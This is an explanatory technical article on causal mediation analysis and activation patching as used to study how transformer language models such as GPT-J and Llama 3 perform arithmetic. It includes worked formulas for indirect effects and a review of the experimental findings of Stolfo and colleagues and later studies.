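# Causal mediation analysis of arithmetic in language models and what it shows about numeracy

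## How a transformer takes in numbers and gives an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Many such models complete "226 - 68 =" with 158, even though their developers did not program rules of arithmetic into them. Since 2023, researchers have looked for the calculation behind such answers by changing one part of the model at a time while it runs. Their main framework is causal mediation analysis, a method from causal inference for measuring how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

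Arithmetic suits causal mediation analysis because a researcher can generate thousands of problems, knows the right answer to each, and can change one number while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. A model could have learned to solve these problems with a general procedure, something like column subtraction, or by storing a large number of individual results. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) set out to decide between these two explanations, using "226 - 68 =" as their running example.

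### From text to vectors

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024 with about 8 billion parameters, the prompt "226 - 68 =" becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model predicts the answer from the position of the last token, the equals sign.

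For each token, the model looks up a vector called the token's embedding. The number embedding of 226 is a list of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in GPT-J, an older model) that is the same in every prompt. The lookup itself puts 226 no closer to 227 than to "cat", so any order among the number embeddings comes from training.

### The residual stream

From this point on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 32 in Llama 3 8B, and in each layer two modules add something to it:

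$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the attention module and $m$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The new vector is the previous vector plus the attention and MLP outputs. After one or more layers, the vector at 226 is a number representation rather than the number embedding, and it can contain any information the modules have added.

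Because every step is an addition, the final vector at the equals sign in Llama 3 8B is the sum of one embedding and 64 module outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name this additive structure as a main reason why transformers suit such analysis. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for any one input, approximately reweights the contributions.

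Attention is the only module that moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at 226 therefore contains no information about 68, and the model can combine the two operands only at the 68 token or later. Each attention module has several heads (16 per layer in GPT-J). A head compares a query vector from the receiving position with a key vector from each position it can draw on, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B that, at the last token, puts its weight on the first operand. In the running example, this head copies information from 226 to the equals sign.

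An MLP works on one position without looking at the others. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a long list of activations, and turns these back into a vector of the original size:

$$m = \sum_n k_n v_n$$

Each $k_n$ is the activation of one neuron (a hidden unit of the MLP), and $v_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by $k_n$. A layer of Llama 3 8B has more than 13,000 neurons. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =", it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 163. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, instead use "neuron" for one dimension of the MLP's output. GPT-J has 4,096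 of these per layer, so their neuron counts cannot be compared with those of later work.

Llama 3 and GPT-J also order their modules differently. In Llama 3, the MLP in each layer receives the residual stream after attention has added its output. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so information that attention moves to the last token in one layer doesn't reach an MLP until the next layer.

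### From the last token to an answer

After the final layer the model takes the vector at the last token and passes it to the output layer, a matrix with one row $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The product of row and vector is a score, the logit $z_v = u_v \cdot h$. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including 158, 148 and "cat". Researchers count the answer as correct if 158 has the highest probability. The model calculates the answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

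Most studies keep operands and answers to a single token each, for two reasons. First, if a tokenizer splits every digit, a model answering 226 − 68 produces 158 in three passes and takes in its own "1" before it writes "5". A researcher would have to follow three calculations, each with a different input. Even the first digit depends on the later ones, since it is 1 rather than 2 only because 68 is larger than 26. Second, causal mediation analysis compares the probability of one answer with that of another, which is simple when each answer is one entry in the vocabulary. When Stolfo and colleagues included LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model with one token per digit, they had to restrict it to single-digit results.

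Which numbers get a single token depends on the tokenizer. Stolfo and colleagues used operands and results from 1 to 300 in GPT-J because its tokenizer splits larger numbers. Other papers put GPT-J's limit at 361 or 520. The difference may come partly from whether a space precedes the number. GPT-J also has no clean cutoff, because its tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in a body of text. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that the result can be haphazard, so that 710, for example, may have its own token while 711 does not. Llama 3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B split every number into single digits.

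How a tokenizer splits numbers can affect a model's accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to make the groups start from the right, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 improved from 75.6% to 97.8% correct on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Problems in which each number is a single token avoid this complication but cover only small numbers.

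### Numeracy, and what counts as evidence of it

Numeracy is the ability to treat numerals as quantities, which includes knowing their size, comparing them and calculating with them. A correct answer of 158 does not establish numeracy, because a stored table of results would also give 158. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. A system that judged by size should find the comparison easiest when the hundreds digit differs. The model was right in 92% of those cases, compared with 97% when the tens digit differed and 94% when the units digit did. The test covered one model and a simple form of question, but this pattern is odd for a system that compares magnitudes.

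Researchers therefore need to distinguish three questions: whether the model answers correctly, whether numerical information is present inside it, and whether it uses that information to reach its answer. They can answer the first with accuracy tests, but need access to the model's internal states to answer the other two.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a language model's internal states. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B, to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possible ones. The probes succeeded only at the last token, and only from layer 16 onwards. So halfway through the model, the state at the last token contains the answer in a form that a simple classifier can read. A probe cannot show whether later layers use the answer in that form, because the probe is not part of the model.

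The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used it on GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". The correct sum emerged around layers 35 to 40, but the model predicted it confidently only in the last layer. When the operands and results were below 100, the sum appeared as early as layer 26. The lens tends to detect an answer later than a probe would, because a state can hold the answer in a form that the output layer does not yet translate into the right token.

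An intervention changes a state and lets the run continue. Levy and Geva first trained probes that recovered all the digits of a number from the states of Llama 3 8B with an average accuracy of 91%. They then gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the representation of 375 along the two directions that the probe for the tens digit had identified. If the model relied on those directions, it should continue as though the number were 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of attempts for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and units digits. About half of all attempts came close. Swapping in a random number would succeed in 0.1% of cases, so the directions play a part in the calculation. The success rate is still far below the probes' accuracy, and Levy and Geva say the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may have moved some of the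 information on before layer 3. Activation patching, the intervention behind most findings on arithmetic, replaces a state with one from a different prompt instead of editing it.

### The models, and why their weights must be open

Most of the evidence comes from three families of models: GPT-J and Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Llama 3, from Meta. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested one model from each family on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

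| Model | Year | Parameters | Numbers with a single token | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | 0 to 361 | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2023 | 6.9 billion | 0 to 557 | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 0 to 999 | 98.0% |

These scores depend on the set-up. Stolfo and colleagues measured 69.3% for GPT-J on additions with numbers up to 300, phrased in several ways. Many of the internal experiments use only prompts that the model completes correctly, so they show more about how it succeeds than how it fails. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The findings cover one-step problems with an immediate answer and don't measure what current systems can do.

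Researchers keep returning to these models because anyone can download their weights, the trained parameters. Reading or overwriting a vector in layer 16 requires the weights. Singh and Strouse could only send text to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they had to use commas to control how the tokenizer split numbers. A company can study the inside of its own closed models, and Anthropic has published such work on addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. GPT-J also has a plain MLP whose neurons are easier to interpret, and Pythia comes with saved copies from many stages of training, which let Nikankin and colleagues follow how its arithmetic developed.

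### Four accounts of the calculation

This work has produced four accounts of how a model gets from 226 and 68 to the answer, 158. They describe the calculation at different levels of detail, so more than one could be true of the same model.

Stolfo and colleagues argue that attention carries information about the operands and operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers process it and write the result into the residual stream.

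Nikankin and colleagues argue that the result comes from many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180. In their account, the neurons don't follow a single overall procedure, and the model gives the right answer because many of them each raise that answer's score slightly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models represent a number by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line for its size. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions by rotation, much like moving a clock hand forward.

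In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the result, in parallel and largely independently of one another. They report such groups even in models that represent a three-digit number as one token.

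## How causal mediation analysis measures a component's part in an answer

The definitions behind activation patching are older than language models and come from general work on cause and effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl discussed a drug for a disease that causes headaches as a side effect of treatment. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore influences recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the total effect, which combines both influences.

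To separate them, Pearl imagined two mixed situations. For the natural direct effect, patients receive the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect, patients do not receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. If $Y$ is the outcome, $Z$ the mediator, $x$ treatment and $x^*$ no treatment, the three effects are:

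$$TE = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$NDE = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$NIE = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. Pearl described a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's direct effect, measured without aspirin, is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the combination works. Language models are not linear, so the effects of their components may not add up to the total either.

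In medicine, the natural effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But a researcher can run a language model on the same prompt as often as necessary and set any internal state to any value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this control to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The prompt took the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head took the place of the aspirin.

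One of the prompts Vig and colleagues used was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man".

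On a related set of sentences, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Such concentration makes the method useful because it narrows the search to a few components. Vig and colleagues used relative changes because the raw ratios varied widely between sentences. The main formula for arithmetic also uses relative changes, and this choice strongly affects which results count as large.

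### The procedure for arithmetic

Suppose the source prompt is "25 + 7 =", with the result 32, and the base prompt is "14 + 30 =", with the result 44. Stolfo and colleagues measure the effect of a component in four steps:

1. They choose two prompts with the same wording and operator but different operands.
2. They run the model on the source prompt and store the component's output.
3. They run the model on the base prompt and replace the component's output with the stored one. Everything after that point is computed as usual from the altered residual stream.
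4. They compare the probabilities of 32 and 44 with those from an unaltered run on the base prompt.

This procedure is called activation patching. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda call the source prompt "clean" and the base prompt "corrupted", as do many other papers. In arithmetic, the "corrupted" prompt is usually another ordinary problem.

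Stolfo and colleagues repeated the procedure for every attention and MLP module at every token position. For each of the four operators, they used six phrasings with 50 pairs of prompts per phrasing, and they placed two solved examples before each question. Testing all the modules of one type in GPT-J took about 15 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

Nikankin and colleagues use the same measure, but their example of a source prompt for "226 - 68 =" is "21 + 17 =". Both the operator and the operands differ, so a component's effect can reflect information about either. They also leave out the solved examples and keep only problems that the model answers correctly, to avoid picking up components unrelated to correct arithmetic.

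### What the indirect effect measures

Let $r$ be the source result, $r'$ the base result, $P$ the probability in the unaltered base run and $P^*$ the probability after patching. Stolfo and colleagues define the indirect effect (IE) as the average of two relative changes in probability, each of which equals a ratio minus one:

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')} - 1\right)\right]$$

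The first term grows when patching makes the source result more probable, and the second grows when it makes the base result less probable. So doubling the probability of 32 contributes as much as halving the probability of 44. Only the ratios matter, and a probability can increase twentyfold and still be tiny. Two invented cases illustrate this:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 32, before and after | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.0001 → 0.002 |
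| Probability of 44, before and after | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| First term | 19 | 19 |
| Second term | 1 | 0 |
| IE | 10 | 9.5 |
| More probable of the two results | 44 | 44 |

In case A, patching brings the model close to switching from 44 to 32. In case B, the probability of 32 stays at 0.2% and the probability of 44 is as high as before. The IE values are nearly the same, and the answer stays 44 in both cases.

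Neither term in the formula can fall below −1, but there is no comparable upper limit, so a few extreme pairs can dominate an average. If patching raises the probability of the source result from 0.0001 to 0.1 in one pair out of a hundred, that pair alone adds about 5 to the average IE.

Stolfo and colleagues checked their results with a second measure based on logarithms:

$$IE_{log} = \left[\log P^*(r) - \log P(r)\right] + \left[\log P(r') - \log P^*(r')\right]$$

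With natural logarithms, case A scores 3.69 and case B scores 3.00. Logarithms reduce the influence of extreme values, but a difference between logarithms is still the logarithm of a ratio, so the second measure does not show whether a large effect comes from a result that remains very improbable.

Both measures also cover only two answers, the source result and the base result. Suppose a component carries only the first operand. Inserting its output from "25 + 7 =" into "14 + 30 =" should push the model towards 25 + 30 = 55, which is neither of those results. IE would include the fall in the probability of 44 but not the rise in the probability of 55.

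Researchers also need to count how often patching changes the model's answer, and what the answer changes to. Stolfo and colleagues did this for pairs of prompts with the same correct result, treating the most probable number as the model's answer. They counted changes from wrong to correct separately from changes from correct to wrong.

### Pairs with the same result

A component can have a large IE because it carries the operands or because it carries the result, since both differ between "25 + 7 =" and "14 + 30 =". Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that holds only the result should then have little effect, because its output should be much the same on both prompts. Patching one that holds the operands should still disrupt the calculation. In GPT-J, this comparison distinguished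 the later MLPs from the attention modules.

The comparison has a complication, because the formula behaves differently when $r = r'$. Both terms now refer to the same probability. With $x = P^*(r)/P(r)$, the first term becomes $x - 1$ and the second becomes $1/x - 1$, so:

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x} - 2\right) = \frac{(x-1)^2}{2x}$$

This value can't be negative, and it is the same whether patching doubles the probability or halves it. Moderate changes give small values. If the probability of 32 falls from 0.60 to 0.30, $x$ is 0.5 and IE is only 0.25. To reach the value of 10 from case A, the probability would have to fall from 0.60 to about 0.03. An increase from 0.60 can give an IE of at most 0.13, since the probability can't exceed 1.

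When the two prompts in a pair had different results, most of the IE in cases A and B came from the source result, whose probability started low and could increase many times over. In a result-preserving pair, both prompts have the same result, so there is no second number whose probability can rise this way. Part of any drop in IE between the two settings therefore comes from the formula itself, and the raw values can't be compared directly.

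The logarithmic measure has a similar problem. Its two parts always cancel when $r = r'$, so Stolfo and colleagues use the size of one part instead. Halving the probability then gives a value of 0.69.

### Relative importance

Stolfo and colleagues compare the two settings by looking at how the effect is distributed among the MLPs. For a subset $M^*$ of all the MLPs $M$, counted separately at each layer and token position, they define relative importance (RI) as:

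$$RI(M^*) = \frac{\sum_{m \in M^*} \log(IE(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m \in M} \log(IE(m) + 1)}$$

The subset of interest is the MLPs at the last token in the second half of the layers. Measuring its share of the indirect effect (IE) allows a comparison with other MLPs on the same pairs. If every MLP's IE falls when the result is held constant, the subset's share can stay roughly the same. A large fall in the share means that other MLPs now account for a larger part of the effect.

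The logarithm keeps one very large IE from dominating the total. If three MLPs have IEs of 10, 1 and 0.25, the first has 89% of the plain sum but an RI of 72%. The logarithm also makes RI depend partly on the scale of the IEs. If all three IEs were ten times smaller, the first MLP's RI would rise to 85%, even though their proportions would be the same. Small differences in RI between the two settings are therefore weak evidence.

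RI also does not measure what percentage of the answer a group of MLPs produces, because the same influence can be counted twice. If an early MLP influences the answer by changing a later MLP's input, that influence can appear in the IE of both. RI cannot be used to tell whether MLPs matter more than attention, because its sums include only MLPs.

### Other prompts and other measures

The same four steps can trace information about the operator. Stolfo and colleagues keep the operands and change the operation, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product. Components with a large effect on these pairs carry information that depends on the operation in the prompt.

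Some researchers in other areas make the base prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the tokens with similar ones. When they tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect among the MLPs was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the effects were more concentrated with replaced tokens. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would not reach on ordinary text, so they recommend replacement. The arithmetic studies also use replacement.

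Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring the difference between the logits of the two results, partly because changes in probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. The softmax divides by the same sum for every token, so $z_r - z_{r'} = \log P(r) - \log P(r')$, and the change in the logit difference after patching equals $IE_{log}$. Used on its own, the logit difference therefore has the same weakness as $IE_{log}$ in case B.

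Zhang and Nanda then divide the change by the full gap between the source run and the base run, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that patching one component did as much as changing the whole prompt. Suppose the probabilities of 32 and 44 in the source run are those of the base run swapped. Case A then scores 0.45 and case B only 0.17. The division helps because it accounts for how far the model initially was from answering 32.

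Kantamneni and Tegmark also report a "logit difference", but they mean the change in a single logit, that of the source result. Their two prompts differ in only one operand. The logit differences in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

### Path patching and two meanings of "indirect"

A component can affect the answer by adding a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of 32 at the output layer, or by changing what later components do. Activation patching measures both effects together, while path patching separates them by limiting which later components can respond.

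The method first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 completes sentences with people's names. The researcher chooses a sender (the attention head to patch) and a receiver (the place to measure its influence). The researcher then runs the model on the base prompt, taking the sender's output from the source prompt and holding all other heads at their base values. The researcher saves what arrives at the receiver, then inserts it there in a fresh run on the base prompt. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the change in the logits is the sender's direct effect.

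When every later component is held at its base value, the final vector changes only by the difference between the component's two outputs. If we ignore the final layer normalisation, the logit of a token $v$ changes by:

$$\Delta z_v = u_v \cdot (m_{source} - m_{base})$$

The original version let the MLPs respond, so influence passing through them counted as direct. That would be misleading for arithmetic, where much of the calculation may happen in later MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark count influence through later MLPs as indirect.

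Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes through a network. Consider a network with two modules, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running vector. Its output is $x + f_0(x) + f_1(x + f_0(x))$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output, and can be given a separate copy for each:

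$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1(x_2 + f_0(x_3))$$

Using the source input for $x_3$ and the base input for the other copies measures only the effect along the route that passes through both modules. Each additional module doubles the number of routes, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the measured effect corresponds to what Pearl called a path-specific effect.

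Terminology differs between papers. Vig et al. and Stolfo et al. follow Pearl and call the effect of patching a component "indirect" because the change in the prompt reaches the answer through that component. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the same quantity the "total" effect and use "indirect" only for the part that passes through later components.

| What the researcher measures | Stolfo and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
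|---|---|---|
| The whole effect of patching a component | Indirect effect | Total effect |
| The part that reaches the output without passing through later components | No separate name | Direct effect |
| The part that passes through later components | No separate name | Indirect effect |

From here on, "indirect effect" or IE means the whole effect of patching a component, and "direct share" means the part of that effect that reaches the output without passing through later components. The direct share differs from Pearl's direct effect, which is the influence that bypasses the patched component entirely.

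### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component and each pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 28 MLPs at the last token of GPT-J, but Llama 3 8B has more than 400,000 MLP neurons at the last token alone. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

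Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then uses one backward pass, the same operation that training uses, to calculate how sensitive the chosen measure $L$ is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying this sensitivity by the actual difference between the two prompts gives the estimate for a component with activation $a$:

$$\hat{I} = (a_{source} - a_{base}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{base}$$

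The estimate assumes that the measure keeps changing at the same rate as at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which this assumption makes the estimate miss important components. The first occurs when the measure barely changes near the starting point. For example, an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely reacts to a small change in its query, so the estimate is close to zero even if the full change would move its attention to another token. The second occurs when a component's direct and indirect contributions almost cancel, so a small error in one of them can remove most of the estimated effect.

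Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for connections between components. The two were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large.

A common remedy is to average the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts instead of using only the starting point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains how this reduces the problem of flat regions, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses such a variant for all its circuit experiments. Averaging takes more computation because each point needs its own backward pass.

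Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and much less from the patched component itself. They add a term for this curvature. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, the corrected estimate is:

$$\hat{I}_{corrected} = \hat{I} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta$$

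If the added term is about as large as the original estimate, the original is unreliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that applies the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The result is still an approximation, and Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to shortlist components and then measuring those with activation patching.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with the contribution from another problem. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. An average over arithmetic prompts keeps what they have in common, such as a general tendency to predict a number, and removes what is specific to 226 and 68. The component may never produce either value on a real prompt, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual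 input rather than from the loss of information.

Patching one component shows how much the answer shifts when that component behaves as it would on another problem. Ablation can also test whether a group of components is enough to produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues keep a proposed circuit $c$ intact and mean-ablate everything else. For each problem they divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, and call the result $NL$. They then define the circuit's faithfulness as:

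$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the complete model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the complete model, and 0 means it does no better than the averages alone. The evaluation uses only problems the model solves, so $NL(M)$ is always 1.

High faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose $NL$ is 0.40 with everything ablated and 0.94 with the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. But on a single problem, an $NL$ of 0.94 means that some other token has a higher logit than the correct answer, so the circuit gets that problem wrong.

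## The view that attention carries the operands and MLPs produce the result

In Stolfo and colleagues' account, attention carries the operands to the last token, and the MLPs there produce the result. This describes where the calculation happens but does not explain how an MLP gets from 226 and 68 to 158.

The experiments used GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The prompt templates ranged from "Q: How much is 25 plus 7? A:" to "25 + 7 =". GPT-J was tested on 1,200 pairs of prompts, and LLaMA and Goat on fewer, at 20 pairs per template. The pairs included problems that the models got wrong. GPT-J got about a third of all its problems wrong, answering 82.8% of multiplications correctly but only 40.8% of divisions.

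### Four places with a large effect

When Stolfo and colleagues patched every module at every token position in GPT-J, the indirect effect (IE) was high in four places: the first-layer MLP at each of the two operands, attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

The effects at the first-layer MLPs provide little evidence about arithmetic, because the two prompts differ only in their operands and the first modules to process those tokens will always pass on the difference. The effects at the last token are more informative. That token is the same in both prompts, so a module's output there can differ between the runs only if attention has carried information over from the operands.

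The architecture implies that attention moves information about the operands, but not what form that information has when it arrives. The vector at the second operand can draw on the first, so GPT-J could add 25 and 7 at that position, and attention could then move the result, 32. The late MLPs would only have to pass the number on. High effects in both attention and MLPs are as consistent with this possibility as with the view of Stolfo and colleagues.

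Information about the operator takes a similar route. When only the operator differed between the prompts, the indirect effect was high in the early MLPs at the operator token and again in attention and MLPs at the last token. For all four operations, the indirect effect of the last-token MLPs peaked at layer 19.

### Separating operands from results

Result-preserving pairs, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, help show whether attention carries the operands or the finished sum. If it carried the sum, it would carry 32 in both runs, and patching it should change little.

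The attention effects were spread over the layers in much the same way as before, with the highest value at layer 13 in both settings. But the effects of the late MLPs dropped sharply. The table gives their relative importance (RI) among all the MLPs.

| Model and number format | Correct answers | RI, different results | RI, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, digits | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
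| GPT-J, number words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, digits | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, single-digit results | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat, single-digit results | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention carries the operands and that the late MLPs add information about the result. The fall in RI appears in every model, and also when prompts use words such as "seven" instead of digits.

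When the two prompts in a pair had different results, the last-token MLPs in GPT-J had their largest effect at layers 19 and 20. When the results were the same, the largest effect was at layers 14 to 18. The IE formula can't easily explain this shift, because it lowers the values for result-preserving pairs at every layer. The earlier layers therefore seem to work on the operands, and layers 19 and 20 on the result. This order fits GPT-J's design, in which information that attention moves in layer 13 first reaches an MLP in layer 14.

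GPT-J's answers also changed in a matching way, and counting those changes doesn't depend on the IE formula. Suppose GPT-J gets 14 + 18 wrong but 25 + 7 right. Inserting an MLP output that represents 32 should help it, while inserting one that represents 25 and 7 should not. On result-preserving pairs, patching was most likely to correct a wrong answer at layers 19 and 20, and most likely to make a correct answer wrong at layers 14 to 17.

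### Retrieving a number and recalling a fact

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the late MLPs matter simply because the answer is a number. They gave GPT-J questions such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", which only require finding the right number in the prompt. GPT-J answered 86.7% of them correctly. The two prompts in each pair differed in the item the question asked about. The RI of the late MLPs was 8.7%, far below the 40.2% for arithmetic.

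The low RI for retrieval is more likely to reflect the absence of a calculation than the fact that the retrieval pairs differ in a word and the arithmetic pairs in numbers. The experiment on operators also changed only the wording of the question, and the RI there was 31.4%.

For factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the RI was 4.2%. The strongest effects came from early MLPs at the subject, here "Paris", where earlier research had also located factual recall. So GPT-J relies on MLPs for both kinds of answer, but at different positions and depths.

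Stolfo and colleagues then ranked the 4,096 output dimensions of the layer 19 MLP by their IE on each task and compared the top 400. Two random rankings would share 9.8% of their top 400.

| Tasks compared | Shared among the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits and with number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual questions | 9–10% |

The same dimensions often matter for "5 + 7" and "five plus seven", so layer 19 does not just respond to the written form of the numbers. The overlap with the retrieval task is about twice that expected by chance, perhaps because both tasks end in a number. The comparison covers only numbers up to 20 and ignores effect size, so a dimension ranked first counts the same as one ranked 400th.

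### Which attention heads carry the operands

Stolfo and colleagues patched each attention module as a whole and left the individual heads to later work. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) examined all 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B. Its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so they had the model predict one digit at a time. Given "42 plus 34 is equal to 7", for example, the model has to supply the 6.

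The second prompt in each of their pairs kept the numbers but removed the calculation, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to 7". They used path patching to measure how much each head changes the logit of the correct digit, either directly or through later MLPs. Fewer than 5% of the heads had a notable effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Patching the strongest, head 22 in layer 12, lowered the logit by 14%. MLPs had almost no effect before layer 17 and a much larger one after it.

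At the last token, some of the important heads put most of their attention on the operands, and the others put it on the operator, whether it was "+" or "plus". Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not whether the model uses it, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a calculation. This reduced accuracy by around 70% for the most important heads and by at most about 2% for randomly chosen ones.

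The damage extended to other kinds of problem. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. Given the prompt "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", the intact model predicted 8 and the damaged one predicted 3, repeating the last digit of the starting year.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the vectors entering and leaving each MLP with the output-layer vectors of the numbers. The input to the MLPs became more similar to the operands between layers 12 and 17, then gradually less similar. From layer 17 onwards, the MLPs moved the stream towards the correct answer and away from other numbers. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B showed the same sequence at slightly different depths. In one example, "4 + 3 =", the MLPs most strongly promoted 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1, and then 7 from layer 22. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model first finds the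 approximate answer and then refines it, although a single small sum is weak evidence for that.

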